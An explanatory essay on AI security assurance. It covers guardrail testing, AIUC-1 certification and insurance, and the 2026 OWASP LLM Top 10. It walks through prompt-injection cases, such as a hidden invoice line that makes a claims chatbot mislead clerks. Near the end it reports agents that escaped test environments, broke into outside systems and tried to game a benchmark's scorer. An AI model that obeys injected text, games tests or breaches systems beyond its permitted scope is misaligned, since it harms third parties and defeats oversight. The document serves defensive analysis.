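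Standardised testing of the commercial products has barely begun. In March 2026 the testing company NSS Labs announced a programme to evaluate guardrails, saying that nobody had yet independently validated them through standardised tests. F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported its white paper on the subject, according to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026). Another laboratory, SecureIQLab, describes its method as non-commissioned in *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*, which has 32 scenarios matched to OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS. In November 2026 *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (Agent Security Index, 2026) listed 17 products and still marked the laboratory tests of Amazon's, Microsoft's and several others as "pending".

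### Schulhoff's case against the industry

Schulhoff, who organised the HackAPrompt competition, thinks most companies gain little from buying automated red-teaming or guardrails. In his account of a typical sale, which he admits is partly speculation, a vendor runs an automated attack on a company's model, gets alarming replies and then offers a guardrail to stop them. He argues that the attack always finds something because every current model is vulnerable, so the company learns nothing it couldn't have assumed.

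He adds that a guardrail that stops 99% of attacks still lets through an enormous number, because the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 has about a million digits. This is the weakest part of his argument, because most of those prompts are gibberish, and counting the ones that would work doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to find one. His experience of live contests is better evidence. Guardrails sometimes slowed the contestants down but did not make them give up.

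In his view most companies don't need the protection anyway. A chatbot that only answers questions can do little harm beyond what a public chatbot could do. If it looks up documents, the company should limit it to those the user may see, and if it runs code, the company should isolate that code. He worries about agents that read material from strangers and can also act, such as an email assistant that could forward private mail because of instructions in a malicious message.

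The claims chatbot shows a gap in this scheme. It takes no actions and its permissions may be correct, yet a hidden line in an invoice can cause it to mislead a clerk, who then pays. Schulhoff also treats bias and false answers as safety problems outside his subject, so his advice does not help companies with them.

He has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He advises companies to hire an expert or retrain their security staff, and he sells a red-teaming course, a certification exam, private red-teaming and consulting. He repeated the argument on a podcast, and the episode's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, links to the course. But some of what he says goes against that interest, since he calls most research on new attacks useless and tells ordinary companies not to red-team a model on its own.

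On 10 February 2026 Schulhoff corrected the essay's account of CaMeL, a defence that works out the permissions an agent needs from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. He had claimed that CaMeL would fail when a task required both reading and sending email. He wrote in the correction that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it. He did not withdraw his criticism of guardrails and automated red-teaming, but the correction makes limiting an agent's permissions look more promising than he had allowed.

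Schulhoff's dismissal of automated testing also goes too far for a company that has never tested anything. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, written by a Giskard toolmaker, compares automated testing to an ordinary vulnerability scan, which costs little and may catch failures early. Scanning the complete chatbot can also find the faults in permissions and connected software that Schulhoff thinks deserve attention.

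### Keeping the guardrail and limiting the damage

Many people who sell AI security accept that attackers will get past guardrails. Palo Alto Networks sells guardrails, but its *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* warns that relying on them alone creates a false sense of security. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler recommended them only as an extra layer because they offer no hard guarantee. According to Zuplo, which sells software that controls access to online services, Anthropic builds guardrails itself but says they are not enough on their own.

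Layered defences also have drawbacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested its own layered defence. The protected system kept 94.3% of its normal performance on standard tasks, but the defence wrongly flagged about one in 18 harmless pieces of retrieved text. Technical documentation was wrongly flagged most often because it contains sentences that look like commands.

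Blue41's *2025 lessons learned from OWASP* advises companies to keep guardrails because they make attacks harder, and to add monitoring of how each agent behaves, which Blue41 sells. Schulhoff's contestants kept trying, but they lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. Monitoring can limit the number of attempts. If the insurer refers a customer to its fraud department after three suspicious invoices, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 3% chance of success, compared with 63% over 100 attempts. This works less well against someone who can submit claims under many names or practise elsewhere on a copy of the guardrail. Monitoring could also hurt honest people. If 1% of honest invoices trigger a false alarm, a garage that sends 100 invoices has a 63% chance of at least one.

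Records are useful even when the guardrail fails. If the insurer keeps each invoice with the guardrail's verdict and the clerk's decision, it can find all the sender's other claims once someone notices the fraud. Schulhoff agrees that monitoring, compliance and governance are valuable, and makes a partial exception for very narrow guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors.

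Portnox's *Nobody's Guardrails Are a Substitute for Yours* points out that guardrails reduce the odds of an attack succeeding but not the damage a successful attack does. Portnox has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access control, which limits the damage, but OWASP, which doesn't sell it, also advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled. If the claims chatbot could approve payments of up to $500 without a clerk, a hidden line that fooled it would cost the insurer at most $500 per claim, whether the guardrail stopped 60% of attacks or 99%. The guardrail's real detection rate would still affect how often the insurer lost that money, but a mistaken estimate of it would be much less expensive.

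## 2025–2026: certificates, procurement checks and insurance

A company that cannot judge a guardrail or a red-team score may want an outsider to do it. In 2025 and 2026, auditors and insurers began to sell that service for AI agents. Over the same period, the British and American governments narrowed the range of harms their own testing institutes would study.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

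On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests the most capable models, the AI Security Institute. The Technology Secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. According to the release, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

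Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the institute's 2023 mandate, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw the government turning towards the use of AI in defence. A government statement to Parliament ten days later, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025), still warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

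On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A separate unit handled the agreement, but the government now hoped to benefit from a company whose models its institute evaluates.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, help NIST write guidelines on AI security, and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome. Carvao (2025),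 in an opinion piece, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

Both governments continued to address widely agreed harms and gave less attention to disputed ones such as bias. That probably makes their institutes' tests more precise, but the institutes offer less help to a customer worried about an unfair chatbot, and neither provides a certificate that the chatbot's seller could show to a buyer.

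### What each instrument covers

Private bodies and standards organisations offer several credentials that sellers can show. These credentials differ in whether the examiner assesses an organisation or an AI system, and in who supervises the examiner.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification bodies | Published in 2023, with certificates available |
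| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Accreditation bodies | Published in July 2025 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls at model providers, application providers and customers | Independent assessors, at least once a year | Version 1.1 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity risks that involve AI | Nobody, since it is guidance | Draft released in 2025 |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | Accounting firms | In use, with a revision covering AI on the way |
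| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent or system of agents | Auditors for the controls, AIUC for the technical tests | In use, with a new release in July 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The insurer could earn a certificate for how it manages AI in general, but the certificate would not rate the claims chatbot. According to an unofficial guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a first audit checks whether the organisation is ready, and a second leads to a certificate that lasts three years. Auditors then return after about 12 and 24 months to check part of the management system.

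National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, supervise certifiers by deciding who may certify, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets specific rules for doing so. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO published those rules. ISO and IEC have also worked on a red-teaming part for ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI.

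Under version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, model providers should commission an assessment at least once a year from assessors independent of the developers, with adversarial testing "where applicable". For a customer such as the insurer, the Alliance's auditing guidelines cover usage logs, yearly policy reviews and whether anyone followed up earlier findings. An auditor could check all of these without sending the chatbot a message.

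NIST offers only guidance and does not certify suppliers that follow it. Besides the Cyber AI Profile, it proposed "overlays" in August 2025 that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including agents.

Of these certificates, AIUC-1 depends most on technical testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose founders include former Anthropic staff, launched in July 2025 with $15 million (Fortune, 2025). Its standard has 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC lists them in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Companies must have an outsider test their AI agents at least every three months for weaknesses such as prompt injection, harmful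 replies, invented facts and misuse of tools.

Some other requirements are much easier to meet on paper. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a company must "implement or document" guardrails. Flagging risky replies for human review is optional.

### The claims chatbot applies for a certificate

Suppose a software company sells the claims chatbot to insurers, and a large customer asks for an AIUC-1 certificate. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one. In the definition that AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board, an agent can select and carry out actions. To fit that definition, this version of the chatbot can also mark an invoice as ready for payment. It still has the old fault, so a line of white text on an invoice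 makes it report that a colleague has verified the claim.

According to Sensiba, the first step is scoping, in which the company identifies the product, the people responsible and the system's architecture with an accredited auditor's help. This step matters most for catching the hidden line, because no later step will find the fault if the agreed scope covers the questions clerks type but not the invoices they upload.

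Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), from the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit, describes how AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the requirements, and then help it fill the gaps. The company might show that it filters incoming text in real time and watches for attacks. Those documents establish that a guardrail is running, but not that it can detect white text on a white background, although somebody listing every source of incoming text might think to ask about that.

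AIUC then runs its technical tests, which involve thousands of adversarial scenarios. This is the step most likely to expose the fault, provided that some scenarios put instructions inside an invoice. The hidden line worked in 12 of 20 tries, so three tries with something similar would reveal it about 94% of the time:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Five thousand typed jailbreaks would not reveal it. The test must also record the right failure, so somebody has to notice that the chatbot gave a false reason for marking the invoice as ready. The chatbot has permission to mark invoices as ready, so a check for unauthorised actions would not catch this.

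Next comes the audit. Under AIUC-1, auditors review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026). Auditors normally examine a sample of the records. If one invoice in 200 carries a hidden line and the auditor picks 25 log entries, the chance that the sample includes at least one is only about 12%:

1 − 0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.12

Even then, the entry may look normal, because it shows a chatbot reporting that a colleague verified the claim. The auditor would have to compare it with the insurer's own records. AIUC's submission recommends keeping records of inputs, retrieved content, tool calls and human approvals. It also recommends treating a model's own account of its reasoning as unverified, which matters here because the chatbot's explanation would repeat the attacker's lie.

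The auditor writes a report, and AIUC reviews it together with the test results before issuing the certificate. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says it takes four to ten weeks and that the certificate lasts 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months.

Quarterly testing is far more frequent than the yearly partial audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but a fault that appears the day after a test could remain for three months. AIUC requires companies to run their own tests before major changes, and it suggested to the Financial Stability Board that a new model, prompt, data source or permission should trigger a review of the controls it affects. Between the quarterly tests, whether this happens depends mostly on the company.

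If the insurer lets customers upload invoices directly, the seller's certificate may not cover that use of the chatbot. AIUC itself proposed that the Financial Stability Board warn banks and other institutions that a supplier's certificate does not show that they have set up the system properly.

### Buyers who ask for a document

Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a seller to pursue AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it. Schellman reports that large buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they assess suppliers, and an accredited auditor's report answers many of those questions at once. When it announced its partnership with AIUC, Schellman (2026) complained that individually written risk assessments slow down purchasing. A standard document therefore helps both the seller and the customer's purchasing department, whether or not it improves the chatbot.

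Government buyers can create a market for assessments on their own. Cloud companies that want US federal customers generally need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP, and firms such as Schellman sell the assessment. Requirements like this can apply to companies that no AI law covers.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, also entered the market by announcing a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination of a service company's general controls that many business customers already request. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 alone does not cover prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised actions. The accounting firm KPMG expects forthcoming changes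 to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI.

Adoption is hard to measure because the companies that publish figures sell the certificates. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) wrote in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that interest in ISO/IEC 42001 had "surged" over the past year, but they gave no number and both work for Schellman. The unofficial guide lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division among the certified companies. In February 2026 Schellman counted more than 60 security leaders in AIUC's consortium, and eight days later AIUC counted more than 75. These leaders are advisers, so their number is weak evidence of how many agents have passed.

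AIUC-1 still appears to be small, since several companies announced in 2026 that they were the first of their kind to hold the certificate or insurance based on it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, said in February that it was the first company with such insurance. In May Fieldguide (2026) was the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory firms. In November the accounting-software company BlackLine said it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Sensiba, accredited the same month, said it was one of only a few firms able to carry out the audits.

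### Putting a price on failure

Insurance creates demand for testing in a different way, because an underwriter can charge more for a riskier agent, exclude some of its failures from cover, or refuse to insure it. If an underwriter thinks an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, and the premium must be higher than that to leave a profit. If tests persuade the underwriter that the chance is 1%, the expected cost falls to $5,000. The prospect of a lower premium gives the agent's owner a financial reason to fix faults and have someone confirm the fixes.

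AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes the first policy of this kind. ElevenLabs put its voice agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, and the results helped insurers decide to cover losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information. AI agents are too new to have a long record of claims, so insurers have to use simulated failures in place of real ones. Until enough real losses accumulate, nobody can check whether agents that do well in the simulations cost insurers less.

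Neely (2026), a governance consultant, reports in the post *AIUC $40m* that AIUC has raised $40 million from investors. He argues that a premium disciplines companies faster than any framework document, and that "the premium becomes the audit". That is plausible for losses that lead to a claim, but less so for harms that nobody claims for. If the chatbot delays payments to customers who write in a second language, few of them will know why, and the underwriter may never hear about it.

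AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, defended the model to Fortune by saying that independent bodies, "not Toyota", carry out crash tests. The article also cites Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company and the laboratories that test electrical appliances as precedents. The comparison with cars is imperfect because a company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate pays for it and chooses which agent to submit. The American institute that car insurers fund for crash tests generally buys its cars from dealers, so the manufacturer neither pays for the test nor chooses the car.

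### For and against the certificate

Certification saves repeated work because one careful test could serve many insurers. If 200 insurers each spent $10,000 vetting the same chatbot, they would spend $2 million on nearly identical questions, and most would ask no technical ones. Certification also sets a minimum standard for buyers who have no security staff and would otherwise rely on the seller's marketing. AIUC-1 is better in this respect than the typical audit Power described, because testers attack the system and must do so again three months later.

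However, the certificate is less useful for comparing sellers than it appears. Each seller chooses its own scope, and AIUC fits the controls to what each agent can do. The certificate also doesn't show the score. According to the notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with people from AIUC and Schellman, an agent either passes thousands of scans or does not. No known agent resists every attack, so a pass must allow for some failures. If the limit were 1%, an agent that failed none of 5,000 attacks and one that failed 49 would hold the same certificate. The test scenarios also come from past incidents, so an attacker using a new method may succeed much more often than the tests did.

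Critics are more worried about who does the checking. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that depends on it. For ISO/IEC 42001, different organisations do most of these jobs. Three national bodies accredit the auditor BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, while for AIUC-1 it audits only the operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba earned full accreditation for AIUC-1 by auditing the customer-service company Cresta while AIUC watched. Outside supervision is strongest for the certificates that require the least adversarial testing and weakest for AIUC-1, which requires the most.

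Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated them, a model that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that the seller also chooses its auditor, and that auditors competing on "fast and easy" service have already damaged trust in SOC reports. His evidence comes from other markets, and he does not report an AIUC-1 certificate that went to an agent that should have failed. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the losses they bear. Other insurers probably bear a good part, since AIUC's announcement credits "leading insurers" with the ElevenLabs policy and the podcast mentions Lloyd's of London. Those insurers have their own reasons to want honest tests, but they rely largely on AIUC's results to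 judge the agents.

The head of Schellman, one of AIUC's partners, has raised a related objection (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She criticised September's White House accord with AI companies for calling for independent assessments without defining independence, a gap that some US states have begun to address in law. She wrote that if a firm helped design the controls it later reviews, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny". According to Schellman, AIUC helps applicants repair their policies and technical safeguards and then tests them. Desai nevertheless praised the joint offering with the AICPA as a promising step. Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits, so it has an interest in both stricter rules for assessors and the success of this scheme.

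AIUC declares its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few testing companies could become "a source of correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC's test scenarios contained no invoices with hidden text, every claims product it certified could have the same untested weakness, and insurers that bought different products would wrongly think they had spread their risk.

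Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The advice is sound, but following it takes time and some expertise. The podcast notes mention a 100-page audit report. A small insurer with nobody to test a chatbot probably has nobody to read the report closely either, so the buyers who depend most on the certificate are the least likely to notice that its scope left out uploaded invoices.

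## August 2026: the OWASP list is tested against incident records

AIUC bases its simulated attacks on past incidents. In August 2026 OWASP also began using incident records, in its case to help rank the risks on its list for language-model applications. Until then the ranking had depended on contributors' judgement. Steve Wilson, who started the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

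### Three-quarters vote, one-quarter incidents

The project leads gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The project set aside 1,075 records, about 14%, that lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639.

Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks mattered most. Their votes made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data one-quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who called the list a consensus product and wrote that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They thought a one-quarter weight was enough for the data to move an entry by a tier where it differed widely from the vote.

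The table compares the two latest editions using details from SC Media and from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by Invicti, which sells application-security tools.

| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Now covers instructions hidden in images or audio |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Vote and incident data agreed |
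| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Vote and incident data both supported the rise |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Now covers misplaced trust in model files |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Now covers tampering during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters worried more about requests that run up huge bills |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Incident data ranked it far higher than voters did |
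| Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | 8 | Now covers anything the model reads but the user should not see, such as descriptions of its tools |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Same scope: flaws in the search index that supplies a model with documents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Wider scope, but other entries became more urgent |

A risk can fall in the ranking without getting smaller. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell because everything above it had become more urgent. A company that has already dealt with prompt injection but displays its model's output unchecked should fix that without first working through the nine entries ranked above output handling.

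An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose prompt injection scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 1 in the incident data, while misinformation scores 4 in the vote and 9 in the data:

prompt injection = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75

misinformation = 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25

| Weight of the vote | Weight of the incidents | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 7.75 | 5.25 |
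| 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 75% | 3.25 | 7.75 |

Swapping the weights also reverses the order, and the two entries tie when the vote counts for about 57%. At OWASP's weights, an entry that scored 7 or less in the vote could not overtake prompt injection in this example, even if it scored 10 in the incident data. The incident records could therefore move entries in the middle of the list much more easily than they could displace a clear favourite at the top. Anyone judging the weights would want to know whether the project leads set them before or after seeing where the data ranked prompt injection.

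### The missing prompt injections

Incident counts alone would have left prompt injection off the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Alternatively, security experts and the companies that sell protection may overrate the risk.

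OWASP's explanation is plausible but hard to disprove as stated. If a high incident count shows that a risk is serious, and a low count shows that people are working hard to prevent it, no count could lower the ranking. Defences are also probably too weak to account for the low count by themselves. Guardrails that do well on fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt, and the 2026 edition advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled".

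Database injection is another reason for doubt, because it shows that a weakness can have good defences and still produce many recorded cases. Programmers have known how to prevent it for decades, yet researchers still add thousands of new cases to the CVE catalogue of software flaws each year.

A better argument for OWASP's view is that many attacks succeed but do little damage because the fooled model has tight permissions. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Few companies publish their log entries, so these attacks would rarely be counted. Whether this explains the low count matters to a company choosing between a guardrail and an engineer to review its permissions.

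Decoys could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could put chatbots with fake customer records online, some with ordinary defences and some with none, and count how many attackers got the records. If attackers took records from the undefended decoys every week but seldom from the defended ones, OWASP would be right. If hardly anyone attacked either kind for a year, experts would probably be overrating the risk, at least for ordinary companies. Comparing public reports from real companies would be less useful, because the companies with the weakest defences are also the least likely to notice an attack.

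Guardrail companies also have useful evidence in the prompts they have already blocked. An outside researcher could take a random sample and run it against a copy of the application with the guardrail switched off, as CSET suggested for red-team tests. If 600 of 1,000 blocked prompts work, the guardrail is preventing a lot of incidents, but if only ten work, most of what it blocks is harmless. The company shouldn't choose the sample, since it has an interest in the result.

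Changes over time might also help show which explanation is right. If defences explain the low count, incidents per application should have fallen as the defences spread. Wilson's recollection that the risks were theoretical in 2023 fits the rival explanation slightly better, because few companies had defences then, although few had applications worth attacking either.

### What reaches a database

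The count may also be wrong. As Wilson explained in 2024, prompt injection fits poorly into vulnerability databases, so an attack on one company's chatbot may never get an entry.

A database of harm includes only what somebody has noticed and made public. A judge may point out in a published ruling that a lawyer's brief cites invented cases, but an insurer whose claims chatbot is fooled by a hidden line in an invoice may pay the claim without any public record of the attack. Misinformation would then look more common than prompt injection even if both happened equally often. Many countries also require companies to report leaks of personal data, which may be one reason the vote and the records agree so well on sensitive information disclosure.

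New reporting laws may not fill this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this duty with OWASP's concern about excessive agency and describes the duty as "aimed elsewhere". An insurer that gave its own AI agent too much power would probably have nothing to report under it.

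Classifying the reports adds more uncertainty. If someone finds the hidden line and reports it, the incident could fit three entries, because the cause was prompt injection, the clerk received misinformation, and a chatbot that could also mark invoices as ready for payment had excessive agency. If each record gets only one label, the classifier's choice raises one entry's count but not the others'. Reports written by people who saw only the false answer would tend to be classified as misinformation.

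Several labels per record would reduce this problem, and *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 incidents, allows them. The dataset mixes real attacks with research demonstrations, and labels each entry as curated, reviewed or automatic so that users can leave out the less reliable ones. The maintainers also merge some entries, so the total can fall without any change in the number of attacks. The companion software, *genai-incidents*, tracks these merges.

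MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models' incident labels with labels that human reviewers had agreed on. One measure was the share of incidents on which a model chose the same category as the reviewers. For categories with a natural order, such as the severity of harm, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. For example, rating an incident 1 when the reviewers chose 4 is penalised nine times as heavily as being one step off.

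OWASP's ten entries have no natural order, so only the plain comparison suits them, and it needs a separate figure for each entry. Suppose 200 of the 6,639 records concerned prompt injection, the entry that caused the dispute, and the classifier missed 100 of them. If it made no other mistakes, it would be right about 98.5% of the records but would halve the prompt injection count. The 1,075 records that OWASP set aside could also lower that count, because a report that says only that someone "manipulated" a chatbot is easy to discard as too vague.

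OWASP still had reason to use the incident records. Misinformation can do harm without an attacker, and voters with a background in security had placed it near the bottom of the list. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that reports a serious flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An assistant with permission to change live systems could do much more damage. Without the records, misinformation might well have stayed near the bottom, though it rose only two places with them.

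### A separate list for agents

The 2026 edition ranks risks for applications in which a model is one component. In December 2025, OWASP published a companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that act by calling tools and keep memory between sessions. The first list covers the insurer's claims chatbot while it only advises clerks, but the insurer also needs the agentic list once the chatbot can mark invoices as ready for payment.

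The lists overlap, since excessive agency, third on the list for components, is about models that can do too much. OWASP handles this with cross-references. A buyer who asks a supplier to test against "the OWASP Top 10" should say which list, or the supplier could test an agent as though it were only a chatbot.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the high rank for excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that an agent's behaviour differs from run to run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That may work where mistakes are easy to undo, but an insurer may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

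The incident data affect only the order of the entries, and contributors still decide the advice under each one. *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, a blog post by rharang, criticised the previous edition for suggesting that developers use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, to prevent leaks. The technique protects users from an untrustworthy company that runs the model, but not from someone who can send the model questions and read the replies. Hundreds of contributors had not removed the suggestion, and counting incidents would not have revealed the mistake.

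### Sponsors and products

OWASP released the list at the start of August, and on 2 September it announced that people had downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours (OWASP, 2026). It also introduced four new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, all of which sell security products. F5 had bought the guardrail maker CalypsoAI a year earlier. OWASP also presented an expanded directory of AI security products, with a section on red-teaming, and the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing limits on agents while they run. WitnessAI's chief executive praised the standard in the same announcement.

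The project counts more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, so the hundreds of experts who contributed to the list are a better guide to who shaped it.

OWASP now ranks the risks, publishes a standard for controlling some of them and directs readers to companies that sell the controls. Vendors also connect the risks to products in their own marketing. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), a post for the internet company Akamai, summarises the list and introduces Akamai's firewall for AI. The SC Media article was produced in partnership with OWASP, according to its own note, so it is not independent coverage. An appendix to the new edition of the OWASP list matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's and the AI Controls Matrix. This saves compliance staff a lot of work and makes the OWASP labels more useful on a vendor's report.

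There is good evidence that vendors do not control the list. Anyone can join the project and read the result for free, and the incident records came from public databases. OWASP also published the awkward finding about prompt injection, which it could have withheld. Its main advice, to assume that the model will be fooled, does not help vendors who sell a guardrail as a complete solution, though it does help those who sell tools that limit what agents can do.

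Modest bias in the vote might not change the ranking much either. In the invented example, prompt injection would stay ahead of misinformation until prompt injection's vote fell from 10 to below about 6.7. Vendors could have more influence over which entries exist, because the classifiers can only sort incidents into the categories they are given. The list still has no entry for unfair treatment, so a complaint about a biased chatbot would have no obvious place in the count. OWASP could make such gaps visible by publishing the labelled records, including those that fitted no entry, along with the votes grouped by type of employer.

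## 2026: paid evaluators and the first rules for AI auditors

Some of the most widely reported AI incidents of 2026 began during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left test environments that should have been sealed, reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first of these misconfigured tests to April.

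Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report, mentions a similar case at Meta. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged errors in its evaluations of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who was responsible

In a cybersecurity test, an agent is told to break into a practice target, so safety depends heavily on the people who build the practice network. They have to close every route to the outside and watch what the agent does.

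The insurer's claims chatbot can now mark invoices as ready for payment. If the insurer hires a firm to attack the chatbot and the firm mistakenly leaves it connected to the real payment system, a hidden instruction in a test invoice could send out real money. The chatbot would have the same weakness in a sealed test, but the firm's mistake would let it cause a loss.

When a test is misconfigured, much of the blame falls on whoever set it up, but that doesn't excuse the model. A human tester who found herself in a third party's server would normally stop because her rules of engagement would require it, whereas an agent may continue even with the same rules in its instructions.

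The incidents reflect badly on AI testing, whoever does it. Commercial pressure can't fully explain them, since the British institute is a public body that sells nothing. A company that buys a test should ask who seals the test environment, who can stop the agent, and who will warn the victims if something gets out. Gray Swan takes a simple precaution of this kind by requiring a person to supervise every agent in its contests.

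When agents escape a test, their score may also be worthless. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked and were less focused on stealing the answers. Either way, a high score would have shown little about the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

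The incidents also weaken the usual assumption that testing should come just before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. On that view, a red team that first sees the model a month before launch is too late to prevent that harm.

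### Six days at OpenAI

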